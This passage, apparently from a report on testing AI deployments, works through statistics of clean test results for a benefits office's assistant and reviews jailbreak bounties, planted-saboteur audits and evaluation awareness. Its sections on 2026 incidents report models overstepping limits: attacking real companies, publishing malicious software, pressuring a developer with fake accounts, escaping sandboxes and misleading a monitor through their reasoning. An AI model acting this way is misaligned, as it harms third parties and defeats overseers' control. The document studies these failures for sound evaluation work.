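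The office can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no errors to check for clustering. It could look at how the old version's errors clustered, or avoid most of the problem by checking fewer letters from each of many more batches.

Published results often leave out what readers need to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2, where the result was not quite null. Of 328 test prompts, four led to a reply that was judged worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had generated five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per reply, which is the rate that matters to users. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and tests, and none with the information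 needed to judge how far the tests depended on one another.

### A whole campaign is one test

Claim A, that hidden instructions cannot make the assistant reveal another person's file, needs a different kind of test. A serious attacker would send one document, see what happened, and use the result to change the next one, rather than send a fixed list.

Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without knowing what the first attacker learned. Kaur considers counting each attempt as a separate trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

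Say the office hires five teams, each team sends 1,000 documents, and nobody obtains another applicant's file. Treated as 5,000 independent tests, this would put the upper bound at 0.06%. Treated as five campaigns, it puts the bound at 45%. In other words, the office can't rule out that nearly half of all such campaigns would succeed. (The 3/n shortcut would give 60%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for more than 30 trials.)

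A handful of campaigns can still be strong evidence if campaigns usually succeed against unsafe systems and usually fail against acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio formula is the same, but p1 and p0 are now the chances that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and an acceptable one, respectively. In one of Kaur's illustrations, these chances are 90% and 10%, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if the unsafe rate were 1 in 1,000.

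If a red team breaks 90% of inadequate systems and 85% of those that are good enough, five failed campaigns together cut the odds that a system is inadequate by a factor of less than eight. If the team breaks both kinds equally often, its failures are no evidence, because they are equally likely whether or not the system is good enough. A red team's record of breaking nearly everything is therefore a poor guide to what its failures mean. An office relying on the team's results also needs to know how often the team breaks systems that are good enough.

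### Claim A, with a positive control

Testers can estimate how often a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system by running it on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. The office switches off the assistant's safeguards and has five fresh teams attack it. Four of them obtain another applicant's file, so the estimated success rate is 80%.

Suppose also that 10% of campaigns would succeed against an acceptable system. The five failed campaigns against the real assistant then have a likelihood ratio of (0.2/0.9)^5, or about 1 in 1,800. If the office started with even odds that the assistant was unsafe, it should now put the odds at about 1 to 1,800.

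That number is much too good, because it rests on only four successes in five control campaigns. The exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 28% to over 99%. If the true rate is at the lower end, the five failures cut the odds by a factor of only about 3. The evidence could be hundreds of times weaker than the headline figure because the office ran so few controls. With 16 successes in 20 control campaigns, the estimate would still be 80%, but the lower end of the interval would be 56% and the factor there about 37.

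The 10% is even less certain, because the office assumed it. Measuring it would require a system known to be acceptable, which is harder to find than a broken one. If half of the campaigns against acceptable systems succeeded, the factor of 1,800 would drop to about 100, even with the control rate at 80%. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, a cautious choice because it makes the evidence look weaker.

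The office's choice of control is also somewhat questionable, because an assistant with no safeguards is about as easy a target as possible, and the office is presumably worried about flawed safeguards. A more relevant control would keep the safeguards on but plant one fault, say in the rule that limits which files the assistant can open, without telling the teams where it is. Fewer campaigns would succeed against that control, so the clean result on the real assistant would be weaker evidence that it is secure. The evidence would be weaker still if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

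No number of failed campaigns can prove the "cannot" in Claim A, so the office should settle for a narrower statement, such as that a team of this skill, given a week, is unlikely to obtain another person's file.

### Anthropic's bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic has published an unusually full record of a clean result and what followed. It had built classifiers that monitor conversations with its Claude models and block material that would help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company invited outsiders to get past them, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field.

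Participants had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people actively took part, spending a rough estimate of 4,700 hours. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

The participants did find plenty that fell short of that definition. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. Another attack looked universal at first, but it worked because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, so Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't have cared which part of the system failed. The classifiers were also impractically strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic.

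Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. Its evidence that this version was about as robust came from automated tests, in which 4.4% of 10,000 generated attacks succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. In February 2025 it put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak.

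The demonstration doesn't show that the bounty's result was false. The public was apparently attacking a different version, had fewer questions to get through, and could use an automatic grader that showed at once whether an answer was detailed enough. Even without these differences, the two results would be compatible. Counting each active participant as one campaign, zero successes in 183 gives an upper bound of 1.6% per participant. The demonstration's one success in 339 is a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, there would be a 58% chance of all 183 bounty participants failing. Counting all four people who finished the demonstration raises the rate to 1.2%, which is still under the bound. The comparison is crude, because participants differ in skill and can share tips, but the number of people who failed is a better guide to what the bounty could rule out than the "thousands of hours" of attacks.

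### The later classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four versions of the system. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that gets all eight answered at that level of detail.

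| Version | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if it raises an alarm | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

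Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the final version had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company has tested. The counts support this, but they are too small to show much more. If the final version were as easy to break as the one before it, attackers would have found 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and they would have found one or none almost half the time. If it were no better than the oldest version in the table, they would still have found no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. These calculations treat every query as an independent test, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

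No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic had unintentionally run a positive control, testing the bounty on a system that had the flaw, and the bounty missed it. The company then used the same method on the final version, with about a third as many queries, and again found no universal jailbreak. That result is hard to trust much, because the same method had already missed one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also reports that government testers found a range of vulnerabilities in the company's classifiers before and after deployment.

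Anthropic's claim has stayed limited to universal jailbreaks. In June 2026, during the dispute over Fable 5, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) observed that the company still maintained that nobody had found one for its Claude Mythos model, and called the technique behind the government's intervention a potential narrow jailbreak. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't rule out narrow jailbreaks, and one of those was enough to take two models off the market.

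### Looking for saboteurs that someone planted

Anthropic has deliberately used positive controls in another kind of test, the audits it runs before releasing a model to look for signs that the model might work against its developers or users. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early trial of this approach, in which the company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to investigate it blind.

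Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a test closer to the real audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without such training. An automated agent audited all five using about 700 different starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

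The agent alone did much worse. Its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts but lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of them into a report, partly because the harmless models also behaved erratically. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. With a detection rate of one in three, a clean report from the agent would cut the odds that a model was a saboteur by a factor of 1.5 at most. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, another of the company's agents, also working alone, uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. At that rate, a clean report would cut the odds by a factor of a little over 3.

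Bowman detected all three saboteurs, which is encouraging, but three is a very small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval for his detection rate extends down to 29%. If the true rate were that low, a clean audit would cut the odds of sabotage by a factor of 1.4 at most, a smaller reduction than the agent's own estimate gives.

The planted saboteurs were also easy to detect. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide their sabotage, and some wrote in their private reasoning that their goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The researchers expect a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, because an auditor might have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which their automated agents do not yet do well. The experiment's detection rate applies to overt saboteurs, so a clean audit is much weaker evidence that a model is not a careful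 saboteur.

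## Do test results hold for the system in use?

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that a system fails as often in use as in testing. The record of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic suspended together with its sister model Fable 5, is a good reason to doubt this. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic audited its behaviour and rated it roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also got the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of resistance to prompt injection. It later emerged that, during hacking exercises, Mythos 5 had put malicious software on a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it, and had used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code.

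In September 2026 Anthropic conceded that its audit had given no warning of anything this severe. The auditors had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. They have since built one on a simulated internet. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into somebody else's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same results as Mythos 5 in the original audit, did so in 39%.

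Results didn't even carry over well from one simulation to another. Anthropic also gave its models coding tasks that they could not finish without probing the limits of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a test runs:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
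| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Of these five, Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in the hacking exercise and the highest in the coding tasks. Anthropic's commentary says Mythos 5 is the most likely to attempt an escape, but its own figures contradict this. None of the percentages is a forecast for ordinary use, because the automated auditor pushed the models towards bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks.

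### Inputs, tools and effort

The benefits office can expect a milder version of the same problem. Its test payslips may be clean scans that a contractor made up, while applicants send photographs of crumpled payslips, half a document, or a page in another language. The office can check by mixing the test files with a random sample of real ones and asking a colleague, or a simple program, to separate the two sets. If that is easy, the sets differ in some way that could affect the error rate. The office could then draw its test files from the archive. After launch, it should have people check a random sample of live letters and compare the error rate with the one from the test.

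A tested model may also lack the tools, data and users it will have in service. Tests can overstate or understate the risk, depending on what is missing. In the hacking exercises, the testers switched off the safeguards that come with the released models because they wanted to know what the models could do. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth, so the exercises made the product look more dangerous than it is. If the office tested the assistant without its file search, it would underestimate the risk of leaks, because the assistant can't leak files it can't open.

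To find out how much the missing parts matter, the office can run the same attacks on the bare model and then on the model with each part added. It should test Claim A on a full copy of the system with invented applicants. To see the effect on real cases, it can have the assistant draft letters for a few weeks while caseworkers keep writing their own, then compare the two.

Too little effort is harder to notice, because a short test can find no problems even in an unsafe system. The runs in which Claude models attacked real systems lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement from Irregular, the security company that built those exercises, says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A 20-minute test would have missed them no matter how many times somebody ran it. Anthropic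 is now adapting its audits to include runs of thousands of turns.

A plot of new failures against hours spent would show whether the test stopped too early. If testers are still finding new failures when the money runs out, the number they found mostly reflects the budget. The office could set a stopping rule in advance, for instance that the last third of the effort must find nothing new. If it can't afford that, it should include the budget in its claim, stating that a team with two days and a list of known tricks failed to break the system.

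### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being graded, test results will overstate how well it behaves in use, and a larger test of the same kind will only increase confidence in the inflated result. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend) and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a new model because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

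Researchers measure a model's ability to tell that it is being tested in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. The simplest is to search the model's written reasoning and internal activity for signs of suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The share was much higher in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

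Another method uses a probe, a small statistical model that detects patterns in a language model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes could separate test prompts from everyday ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. The AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random everyday one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe can show that a model contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but it can't show that the model acts on that information.

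Testers can also give a model finished transcripts and measure how well it distinguishes tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores depend heavily on the set-up. The choice of model used to write the everyday transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements, and changing it could reorder the ranking of the models tested. A question that worked very well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A low score may therefore result from a poorly chosen question, even when the model can recognise tests.

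Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 29% of runs, the measured rate is 0.71 × 10%, or 7.1%, a tolerable underestimate. But if it suspects a test in 90% of the most important scenarios, the measured rate there is 1%, a tenth of the true rate. A thousand runs without misbehavior would normally rule out failure rates above 0.3%, but only the runs in which the model suspects nothing count as evidence. The bound therefore rises to about 0.4% with 29% suspicion and about 3% with 90%. These figures assume that all suspicion is detected, but according to the system card for Mythos 5, the model doesn't always put its awareness into words.

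### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

In the hacking exercises, models that suspected they were being tested behaved worse, whereas the calculation assumes they behave better. Anthropic found that in every run where a model did severe harm in the simulated exercise, it had described at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of those runs with Mythos 5, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. The direction and size of the bias therefore both depend on the test.

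It also matters whether the model acted because of its stated belief. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it judged that nobody could get hurt, the 82% figure is weak evidence of how it would treat real people. If "this is a simulation" was an excuse, the result is much more worrying. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the original incident, without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been at the time, which suggests that the goal of finishing the task had biased its judgment.

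Mythos 5 had targeted the developer during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its own investigation in October. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but the rate of attack did not fall. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that this would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

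That seems right, with one reservation, which Anthropic raises about its own replications. A model that concludes it is in a simulation during a simulated exercise is correct, and it may take some harmful actions there that it would never take elsewhere. The advice justifies keeping the finding, but its percentage is still uncertain.

Changing one cue at a time is more informative than measuring only a model's awareness of being tested. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic replayed that run with different cues added. With no added cue, the model engaged with the real company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. A direct note from the operator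 cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but was mistaken about having permission, so clearer instructions would have changed its behaviour, but a more realistic test would not.

The newer models in the table did better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. An Anthropic experiment supports the training explanation. When Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more exercises that reward respect for limits, that version's median score for biased reasoning was 2, against 4 for the released model, on a scale where 10 is worst. But Anthropic also measured this in simulations, so AISI's objection applies here too.

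More realistic tests partly address the problem of systems recognising when they are being tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an environment that AISI built for this purpose, which imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Monitoring the system in real use is more dependable, because any suspicion that it is being tested would then be mistaken.

### What the accidents of 2026 say about test environments

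Testers also make assumptions about the test environment, and several of these failed publicly during the summer. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 agent actions, according to an SC Media commentary. OpenAI had assumed that the test environment could contain the agents. Developers test a model to learn what it can do, but they need a fair idea of its capabilities beforehand to choose adequate containment.

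Anthropic later recreated a simplified version of the attack. None of its production models carried it out, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs. That variant served as a positive control by showing that the exercise could elicit the attack, so the null result for the production models is informative. However, the result covers only a simplified exercise in which the model knew it was being evaluated.

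OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Irregular had built the environments for all six. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. These runs therefore measured how a model behaves after its operator has told it something false, whatever the designers meant to measure.

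Six in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500, but the failure rate among runs with an open connection must be higher, and nobody has said how many runs had one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in AISI's exercises, where testers had given it internet access on purpose. The two figures aren't comparable because AISI counted attempts as well as successes, but the gap of several thousandfold shows that a failure rate means little unless the test conditions are known.

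OpenAI and Meta also reported that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests. A mistake by one testing company can therefore undermine results that look like independent evidence about three developers' models. Irregular says the problem came from a single exercise, in which a made-up company's name turned out to match a real web domain. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular never gave a total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

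Irregular now proposes to check its invented names again before each run, since people register new domains all the time. This would catch some collisions, but it would not have prevented the software registry incident, because nobody owned the package name in that exercise until Mythos 5 claimed it. Using names that no outsider can register would be safer, though somewhat less realistic, and actually blocking internet access would be safer still.

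Anthropic's search of its records was itself a test, and it had a false negative. The first scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a batch. In August the company found a fourth incident in that batch, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is decent evidence that those transcripts contain no other incidents as serious, because the scan found the cases already known. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has a weaker null result for its own tests. By the end of August, its initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

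The company also had to correct its interpretation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on realising that its target was real. By September it regretted relying on what the models said about their beliefs. When it reran the newest model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the first stop was a lucky outcome and not the model's usual behaviour.

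The instructions for some of AISI's exercises also mistakenly prohibited the model from using the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. The designers had assumed that an obedient model could succeed, but having a person try each exercise first would have shown that it could not. The exercise's score could not have revealed the wider problem. AISI discovered it when its security team noticed unusual data leaving the building's research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

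SC Media recommends that anyone buying such tests have a dated record of every run that lists the version of the environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets, and the model and safeguards in use. If someone finds a fault months later, the buyer can use the record to check whether it affected their results.

### After release

Attackers keep learning after testing ends, as the public demonstration of Anthropic's classifiers showed. Attacks are also getting cheaper. According to SC Media, researchers at this year's Black Hat security conference put the cost of red-teaming an agent at a fraction of what it had been, a saving also available to criminals. To measure how well earlier test results still hold, the office could bring in a new team every few months, tell it how the current defences work, and record how long it takes to break through them. Replaying last year's attacks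 is cheaper but would mostly show that the vulnerabilities found then are still fixed.

The system also changes. A supplier may replace the model behind the assistant, or the office may edit its instructions, and the old results then describe a different system. Anthropic has described a case in which it discounted a change that testing had detected. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers dropping the exercises a mistake.

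Independent testers can retest a model only if they have access to it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get Anthropic's newest model before release, so AISI's findings about Mythos 5 are of limited help to anyone using the successor. The office should at least ask its supplier for notice of model changes, and run a fixed set of tests and some new ones before accepting each change.

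Staged release limits the damage from problems the tests missed. The office might start with one simple benefit and expand only if the error rate stays low. Each stage has to include enough letters, because finding no errors in 300 letters rules out only error rates above about 1%, ten times the limit in Claim B.

Monitors need testing too. When Anthropic ran the transcripts from its incidents through a monitor that reviews completed runs, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor is itself a language model, and Mythos 5's written reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour reliably, but this was a fairly easy test because Anthropic built them after learning of these incidents. These results give the office another reason to trust a log of opened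 files over the assistant's own account.

### Claim D: 31 of 40 planted errors

Claim D is that caseworkers catch wrong letters before posting them. To test it, the office planted 40 errors in draft letters and asked caseworkers, who knew about the trial, to review them. They caught 31, or 77.5% (exact 95% interval 61.5% to 89.2%). This counts against the claim if the office meant that caseworkers catch nine wrong letters in ten, but supports it, at least under trial conditions, if the office meant more than half.

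Suppose the assistant gets 1 letter in 1,000 wrong, the limit in Claim B. About 1 posted letter in 4,400 would then be wrong at the observed catch rate, or about 1 in 2,600 at the bottom of the interval.

The interval allows only for the luck of the draw among errors and reviewers like these. It doesn't allow for the difference between a trial and a wet Thursday in February, and most of the likely differences point to a lower catch rate:

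- The caseworkers knew that there were errors to find. People, too, can behave better when they know they are in a test.
- Errors were probably far more common than they will be in use. If the 40 were spread over 400 letters, a reviewer met one in every ten. At 1 in 1,000, somebody who approves 20 letters a day will go about ten weeks between errors, and may well have stopped looking.
- Reviewers in a trial usually have time. A backlog gives them a reason to skim.
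- Whoever planted the errors had to think of them. The assistant's own mistakes may be subtler, such as a correct calculation based on the wrong rule.

The last of these could also have the opposite effect if the planted errors were unusually hard to spot. Using real mistakes from the old version of the assistant would reduce this doubt.

The office could get a better measurement by planting errors in ordinary work. It would tell staff that it does this, but not when, and a supervisor would hold back every planted letter so that none reached an applicant. With an error in 1 letter in 200, planting another 40 would take 8,000 letters. That is slow, but planting them more often would make the work less ordinary. If caseworkers then caught only 20 of the 40, the interval would run from 34% to 66%, and the office could no longer say with any confidence that they catch most wrong letters. In the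 meantime, a second person could recheck a random sample of approved letters, which would also turn up kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

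## How does a structured challenge differ from an informal review?

A structured challenge is a review with a written scope, named claims, assigned challengers, agreed criteria and a recorded answer to every finding. In an informal review, a manager circulates a plan, colleagues comment by email or in a meeting, and the manager decides which comments matter. An informal review can easily go ahead without anyone agreeing on what result would be good enough. In one office's trial, caseworkers caught 31 of the 40 errors that the office had planted in their letters, but the office couldn't tell whether that was good enough because nobody had written down a pass mark beforehand.

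An informal review of the assistant might fail in several ways without anybody behaving badly. The caseworkers who doubt the project keep quiet because the director has already told the mayor about it. The lawyer feels "a bit uneasy about privacy", which is too vague to test. A short pilot turns up 1 wrong letter in 600, which looks worse than Claim B allows, but somebody shifts the standard by remarking that people probably make more mistakes than that. The IT manager promises to look at the upload page but then moves to another department, and the finding gets lost.

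### The steps, and what each one prevents

A full challenge runs roughly as follows:

1. The decision-maker signs a scope. It names the deployment under challenge, the systems and documents that the challengers may use, the time they have, and who can halt the work on what grounds. This protects against deference, because a junior challenger can point to the signature when a senior manager objects.
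2. The proposer breaks the case for going ahead into claims and lists the assumptions behind each one. An objection then has to name one of them. "Uneasy about privacy" becomes "I doubt that the software opens only the applicant's own file", which somebody can check.
3. The challengers mark the claims on which the conclusion depends, by asking of each whether the office would still go ahead if it were false. Without this step, a review tends to spend its time on whatever is easiest to discuss.
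4. The decision-maker assigns named challengers to particular claims. Objecting is now their job. In an open meeting, everybody can leave the awkward question to somebody else.
5. Both sides agree what will count as a failure, and how severe each kind of failure is, before anyone runs a test. Nobody can then move the criteria to fit the result.
6. The challengers attack the system and contest the argument. Informal reviewers mostly read the plan, which describes the system as its authors hope it will work.
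7. The proposer answers each finding in writing. The answer may dispute the facts or the severity, but not the criteria. This weeds out mistaken findings and stops the proposer from answering only the easy ones.
8. The decision-maker gives every finding a disposition, which is a recorded decision to fix the problem, restrict the use, accept the risk with reasons, or stop. Each one has an owner and a date, so a finding survives when the IT manager changes jobs.
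9. The challengers retest. A fix may exist only on paper, or may block only the exact document that exposed the problem.
10. Any challenger who still disagrees writes down why, and the decision-maker receives that note unedited. Summaries of meetings often report more agreement than there was.
11. The approval gets an expiry date, and a list of events that end it sooner, such as the supplier replacing the model. Otherwise an old approval goes on covering a system that nobody has reviewed.

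### A register for Claims A to D

The office can keep most of this in a claims register. The owner of a claim has to defend it and answer findings about it, so someone else must run the test. In the register below, the office has narrowed Claim A, because no test could establish the original "cannot", and has added a number to Claim D.

| Claim | Owner | Main assumption | Test | What counts as failure |
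|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a skilled team with a week is unlikely to obtain another person's file through hidden instructions | IT manager | The software lets the assistant open only the applicant's own file | Five new teams attack a copy of the system; five others attack a copy with one planted fault | Any team obtains another person's file from the real version. If fewer than four teams exploit the planted fault, the test doesn't count |
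| B: fewer than 1 letter in 1,000 states a wrong entitlement | Head of benefits policy | The checkers notice wrong letters, and the test files resemble real ones | People check letters from many batches against the case files | The upper 95% bound on the error rate, corrected for batches, is 1 in 1,000 or more |
| C: the new version resists attack better than the old one | Purchasing manager | Human labels show how often the judge errs on each version | Attackers get equal time on both versions, and every attack runs on both | The 95% interval for the difference, corrected for the judge's errors, includes zero |
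| D: caseworkers catch at least 80% of wrong letters before posting | Head of casework | The planted errors are as hard to spot as the assistant's own | Supervisors plant errors in ordinary work and hold those letters back | The lower end of the 95% interval for the catch rate is below 80% |

The 80% figure depends on how much harm the office will tolerate. If it can accept 1 wrong letter in every 5,000 posted, and the assistant gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, caseworkers have to catch four out of five errors. The office chose 80% after seeing the result of the first trial, so it should judge Claim D on a new trial.

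Writing the criterion down also shows that 40 planted errors are too few. Caseworkers would have to catch 38 of them for the lower end of the interval to exceed 80%, and staff who really catch 90% of errors would fall short almost four times in five. With 100 planted errors, the pass mark is 89, and the same staff would pass about 70% of the time. At one planted error per 200 letters, the larger trial would need 20,000 letters. The office may decide that this is too slow and accept a weaker claim, but it should choose before the trial.

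These criteria treat an inconclusive test as a failure, so the proposer carries the burden of proof. That seems right for A, B and D, where a false claim would harm strangers. Claim C matters less because, if it is false, the office loses a reason to prefer the new version, but either version might still be good enough to use.

The challengers should also add a claim that the proposer left out, that drafting is what makes the letters slow. The office can test this by reading the dates on a few hundred old cases, which is probably the easiest test available to it.

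### Effective challenge in American banks

US banks have had a formal concept of challenge since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. The guidance covered quantitative models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The regulators asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed.

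Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management, issued by US bank regulators in 2011, treats effective challenge as dependent on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and their pay reflects the quality of their criticism. Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Influence requires explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from above. A bank could demonstrate influence by citing cases in which validation, the formal checking of a model, changed a model or its use.

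Informal reviews most often lack influence. The 2011 guidance called for validators to have the authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and for control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. Banks were to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or run it only under very tight constraints, until they resolved the problems. Internal auditors had to check the challengers, including whether they had the right incentives to report what they found.

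The Federal Reserve and OCC also explained why challenge from a model's users is not enough. Their criticism may be weak if the model hardly affects them or if change looks expensive. Users also tend to criticize only the parts that affect their own results, and they are less likely to question outputs that benefit them. The same could happen at the benefits office. Caseworkers would soon complain if the assistant slowed them down, but if it helped them finish early, they would have little reason to ask whether the letters were right.

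The 2011 guidance covered several of the other steps. Banks were to write a scope of work for outside reviewers, track issues and their resolution, and review each model at least once a year. Their inventory of models was to name the people responsible and state how long each model should remain valid, in effect an expiry date. The guidance did not require banks to record dissent. It offers no data on whether banks that followed it made fewer mistakes, so it is better evidence of what supervisors came to value than of whether these steps work.

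It is also no longer in force, as the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. Supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

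The successor, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but reduces it to a paragraph about expertise, independence and standing. It omits the yearly review and the warning about users' criticism. It also excludes generative AI, which includes systems that write text, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. A bank that wanted an assistant like the office's would therefore have to design its own review, guided by its general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this gap. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Until they issue further guidance, the older text is more useful as a pattern for reviewing AI, although it has no authority.

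### Threat-led testing in European finance

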